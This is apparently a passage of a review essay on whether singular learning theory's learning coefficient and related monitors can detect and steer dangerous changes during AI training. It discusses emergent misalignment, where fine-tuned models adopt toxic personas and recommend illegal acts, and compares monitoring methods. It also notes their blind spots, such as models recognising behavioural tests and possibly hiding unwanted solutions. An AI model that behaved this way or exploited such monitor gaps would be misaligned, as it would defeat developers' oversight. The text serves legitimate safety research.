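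The team also knew what they were looking for, since they used an existing test for misalignment to pick out the causal features. When they instead ranked features only by activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100, so someone reading through the list might have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was conspicuous.

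OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active after training that made models misaligned. Restoring some of them made misaligned models behave well again, but suppressing many of the same features in an aligned model did comparatively little to make it misaligned. A monitor that tracked only features associated with villains would miss these drops in activity.

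The evidence favours a shift between personas over the formation of a goal. Different features bring out different kinds of misbehaviour: the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm feature does. Some models trained to give wrong answers even named a persona in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Training one misaligned model on secure code for only 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Rao and colleagues' finding about answer length is a reason to be cautious about such quick recoveries, but a lasting goal that guided the model's choices should be harder to remove.

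If fine-tuning mainly selects a persona, the persona must have formed earlier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four public models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Models presumably learn to represent such characters while predicting such text, long before fine-tuning. To find out whether those representations form abruptly, researchers would have to look for the features in pretraining checkpoints, which these persona studies did not do.

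## Could a detected change be understood and acted on in time?

Researchers have so far used the learning coefficient to study completed training runs. To act on a change during a run, a developer would have to notice it in time and work out what it was. Other kinds of monitoring are currently better for both, provided the developer knows what to look for. The researchers who made the 2023 proposal have turned towards shaping a model's structure by choosing its training data. This has worked in a few experiments, but in each one the researchers intervened before training began.

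### Why a finished curve gives no warning

Hoogland and colleagues placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve of λ went flat. During a run, an observer has no later estimates to compare with the newest one, so they can't tell whether a flattening is a plateau, a peak or noise. Suppose the observer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and waits for five more checkpoints, or 2,500 steps, to confirm a turn. In the two-layer language model, the dip in λ before the main growth of the induction heads lasted 2,000 steps, so the observer would confirm that it had begun only after it was over.

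Late detection can still be useful. A developer who keeps checkpoints can return to one saved before the change and lose only the computing done since. For most dangers, the developer must act before the model goes into use, inside or outside the company. The deadline is earlier if the model can do harm during training, as an agent with access to real systems might.

A warning would have to come before the change. In physics, a system often fluctuates more strongly as it nears a phase transition, and *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three kinds of small statistical model, including a neural network with redundant hidden units. As β rises, the posterior concentrates on simpler configurations. Near each transition, it fluctuates between competing configurations, so the variance of a suitable quantity peaks. This suggests that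 advance warning is possible in principle. But the experiments varied β rather than training time, and a sampler tied closely to one checkpoint might never reach the competing configuration.

### What live use would require

Estimating λ for a whole model probably takes little enough compute that a developer could do it alongside training, even for models with billions of parameters. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that a few hundred samples from a handful of sampling paths often gave consistent measurements even in large models, but consistent measurements can still be wrong.

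Finding out which component changed takes much more compute. In *Patterning*, measuring susceptibilities (the responses of components to small changes in the data) for one checkpoint of a 3-million-parameter model took about three times as much compute as training the model. This ratio should fall as models grow, because larger models also train on more data. Training compute therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model 100 times larger, measuring one checkpoint would take about 3% as much compute as training. Measuring fifty checkpoints would still take more compute than training, and larger models have more components to measure.

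The developer would also need a threshold for raising the alarm. Nobody has published how much λ normally varies across many harmless runs of a large model, and estimates from smaller models or other sampler settings aren't comparable. Even a perfect detector of structural change would raise many alarms about harmless learning. A monitor that sounded at every stage boundary in Hoogland and colleagues' language model would have gone off four times, each time for ordinary progress in predicting text.

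### Other ways to watch a run

The simplest alternative is to test the model's behaviour at each checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models for 40 steps to write insecure code, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and tested each one for coding skill and alignment. On average, a model had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The researchers didn't need to predict the change, because they could return to a checkpoint saved before it.

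Behavioural tests can fail if the model recognises them, or if they don't include the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Probes of internal activity partly avoid these problems. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits relevant to alignment, then measured how far fine-tuning moved four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along each. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others.

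Those are good error rates, but the number of false alarms also depends on how rare the danger is. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, a monitor with these rates would usually catch it but would also raise about 20 false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model's activity substantially, so the size of the shift alone isn't a reliable warning. The pattern across the seven traits still separated harmless runs from dangerous ones. The signal could persist in 14-billion-parameter models and in longer runs, though a developer might have to recalibrate the monitor for each new set-up.

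A third approach is to compare the features that a sparse autoencoder finds at different checkpoints, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found persona features. This doesn't require naming the trait beforehand, but researchers still have to sort the important changes from millions of others.

| Method | What someone must supply in advance | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | A suspected behaviour and inputs that bring it out | The behaviour itself |
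| Probing for traits | A list of traits and a direction for each | Movement along those traits |
| Comparing features | A dictionary of features and a way to rank changes | Which features became more or less active |
| Estimating λ | A dataset and sampler settings | That complexity changed, and roughly when |

The claimed advantage of λ is that it requires no prior account of the mechanism. This helps someone worried about a danger that nobody has thought of, but a change in λ reveals very little about what has changed. It would make sense to use λ alongside the other methods. If λ changed sharply while the results of every test and probe stayed the same, the developer would have a reason to look for something new at that point in the run. No published study appears to have tried this or compared λ with the other monitors on the same run.

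### Working out what changed

Studying transitions could make interpretation easier if there are fewer transitions than possible finished models. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, borrowed this argument from developmental biology, where cells pass through a series of branch points as they specialise. For example, ten independent yes-or-no changes can produce 1,024 different models, and the ten changes would be easier to understand than all the models. But if the changes aren't independent, and each one affects which can follow, a tree with 1,024 end points has 1,023 branch points. Studying transitions is then hardly easier, except for someone who follows a single run, which passes through only ten of them.

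Hoogland proposed interpreting a particular transition by finding the training examples responsible for it, using the Bayesian influence function, the tool that Keenan and colleagues adapted to detect backdoors. Researchers can repeat the calculation at successive checkpoints to see how groups of related examples form and change. In an image classifier, pictures of living things separated from pictures of manufactured objects early in training, and pictures of dogs later formed their own cluster.

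An observer can easily recognise a cluster of dogs, but if a model's goal changes, the examples affected might not share any visible property, particularly if the old and new goals call for the same behaviour on all of them. The observer would then know which examples were affected but not what the model had begun to pursue.

### Choosing data to shape structure

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. Arrange them in a table, χ, with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. If dh is a small change in how heavily each kind of data counts in training, the predicted change in the model's structure is

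dμ = χ dh.

A researcher who wants a particular change dμ can then solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the wanted result, or come as close as possible. For example, suppose each extra unit of weight on code raises a component's score by 2, and each extra unit on prose lowers it by 1. To raise the score by 5, the formula gives an increase of two units of weight on code and a decrease of one unit on prose.

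Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. Earlier work had linked the circuit to a direction in the susceptibilities, so they trained new models in which the tokens furthest along that direction had zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. They trained four models with each weighting. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Extra weight made them form sooner, and models with the fourfold weighting often had three induction heads, while normal models typically had one.

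This confirms that the direction identifies data that the circuit learns from. It is a modest test of control, since a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated text if its training never requires it. The changes also had side effects, including altered responses to numbers and parts of words. Calculating enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

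The second experiment comes closer to the problem of goals. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Their training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

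The theory favours the rule with the lower λ, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise λ more for one rule than the other. The strings that raised λ most for nesting were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 strings of this kind, replaced other incorrect strings in a dataset of 200,000 with two copies of each, and trained 100 models on the result. All 100 learned the counting rule. Their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.4%, compared with 31% for models trained on the original data.

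A second dataset, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 49.7%, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen its strings to raise λ for counting. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and much further for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that strictly applies only to very small changes.

Still, they had shifted models from one rule to the other using only strings that both rules classify identically. This is the best evidence so far that measurements of λ can help to choose between solutions that the training loss doesn't distinguish. But they needed finished models of each kind, and they needed the omitted strings to identify which rule a model had learned. Someone with those strings could have added them to the training data instead. Patterning would be more valuable where a developer can recognise an unwanted solution but can't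 safely train against it, for instance because direct training might teach the model to hide it.

Both experiments changed the data once, before training. Wang and Murfet plan a version that adjusts the data as structure emerges, which would return patterning to the original idea of intervening during training. They describe countering power-seeking or deception as possible future uses.

### A test on a reward model

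In the first practical application, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) corrected a bias in a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They often learn to prefer answers that are long or full of lists and headings, because the answers marked as better tend to look like that.

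The team trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 such pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of good and bad answers written in plainer and richer styles. The better answer has the richer style in its easy comparisons, and the worse answer does in its hard ones. The team computed how each training pair affected the loss on each kind of comparison, weighted the training pairs to lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones, and retrained the model with those weights.

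| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterned, 3 measures | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterned, 15 measures | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Weighted by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

(RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The last row comes from one run and the others are averages of five.)

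On the hard comparisons, the original model did worse than chance and the patterned models did better. With three measures, the average over all comparisons barely changed, so the model had mostly traded accuracy on easy comparisons for accuracy on hard ones, as intended. The last row shows that the method did more than penalise length. A crude length penalty made the model favour short answers and damaged its judgement elsewhere, though the team didn't tune this baseline.

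The gain of 14.2 percentage points on hard comparisons is similar to SteerRM's best published gain, 13.2 points on a different model. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a reward model as it runs and needs no retraining. Collecting more data works far better than either method. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on tens of millions of curated pairs, scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons.

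The team used one side effect to test whether they could explain what they had done. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to answer them. On the easy comparisons for these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team suspected that the drop came from training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, because an intervention against length would make the model disfavor those answers. They found 2,112 such pairs whose weights had fallen to about a quarter of normal on average. After they reset those weights and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on hard comparisons remained. With 15 measures, which treat each subject separately, the problem nearly disappeared.

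This is the programme's clearest example of finding the cause of a problem in training and acting on it, but the process was slow. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 data-centre processors, and each correction required another full training run. Reusing the same weights on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but reusing them on a Llama model added only 2.8 points. A developer might therefore do the compute-intensive measurements on a small model and apply the results to a larger one in the same family.

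The result supports the method more than the theory. The changes were so large that 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the better and worse answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at this strength the formula gives only a direction, and that its usefulness is an empirical finding. The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The study also began with a known bias and a benchmark for it, and involved no phase transition or monitoring during training.

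### From detecting transitions to shaping data

The 2023 proposal was to find transitions and, ideally, to intervene when a dangerous one appeared. In its review of 2024, Timaeus listed the discovery of developmental stages, including some not visible in the loss curve, among its successes in basic science. It divided its plans for alignment into "reading" structure from models and "writing" it through the training data. According to a footnote, the developmental perspective remained central, but researchers could also use singular learning theory to interpret a model without studying its development. Timaeus's two projects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, were about how to tell memorisation from real ability in tests and how far a thief could compress a stolen model.

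By September 2025, Hoogland was describing alignment as a problem of choosing data. In a talk that month, he pointed out that most alignment techniques are ordinary training methods applied to different examples, and he hoped that researchers would eventually design a model's values as physicists design materials. He still discussed phase transitions, as a way to understand how data produces structure. He said the team had so far concentrated on understanding learning and had only recently begun to intervene in it.

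In June 2026, *Import AI 461* reported that researchers from Timaeus and AISI had founded a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026). The founders renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). They include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. Singular learning theory is now one of several lines of research there, alongside work on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

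Resolution's founders don't mention phase transitions in their launch announcement, but they keep part of the original idea. They expect learning theory to show which periods of training matter most and "when to intervene to best influence model behavior". They look to Resolution's other research to determine what that behaviour should be. This gives learning theory a narrower and more plausible role than the 2023 proposal did, since a curve of λ can suggest when to examine a model but provides no standard for judging what the observer finds.

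Money is now less of an obstacle. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has committed $108 million to Resolution, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans no large training runs of its own, so it would need a developer's permission to test a live monitor on a frontier model during training.
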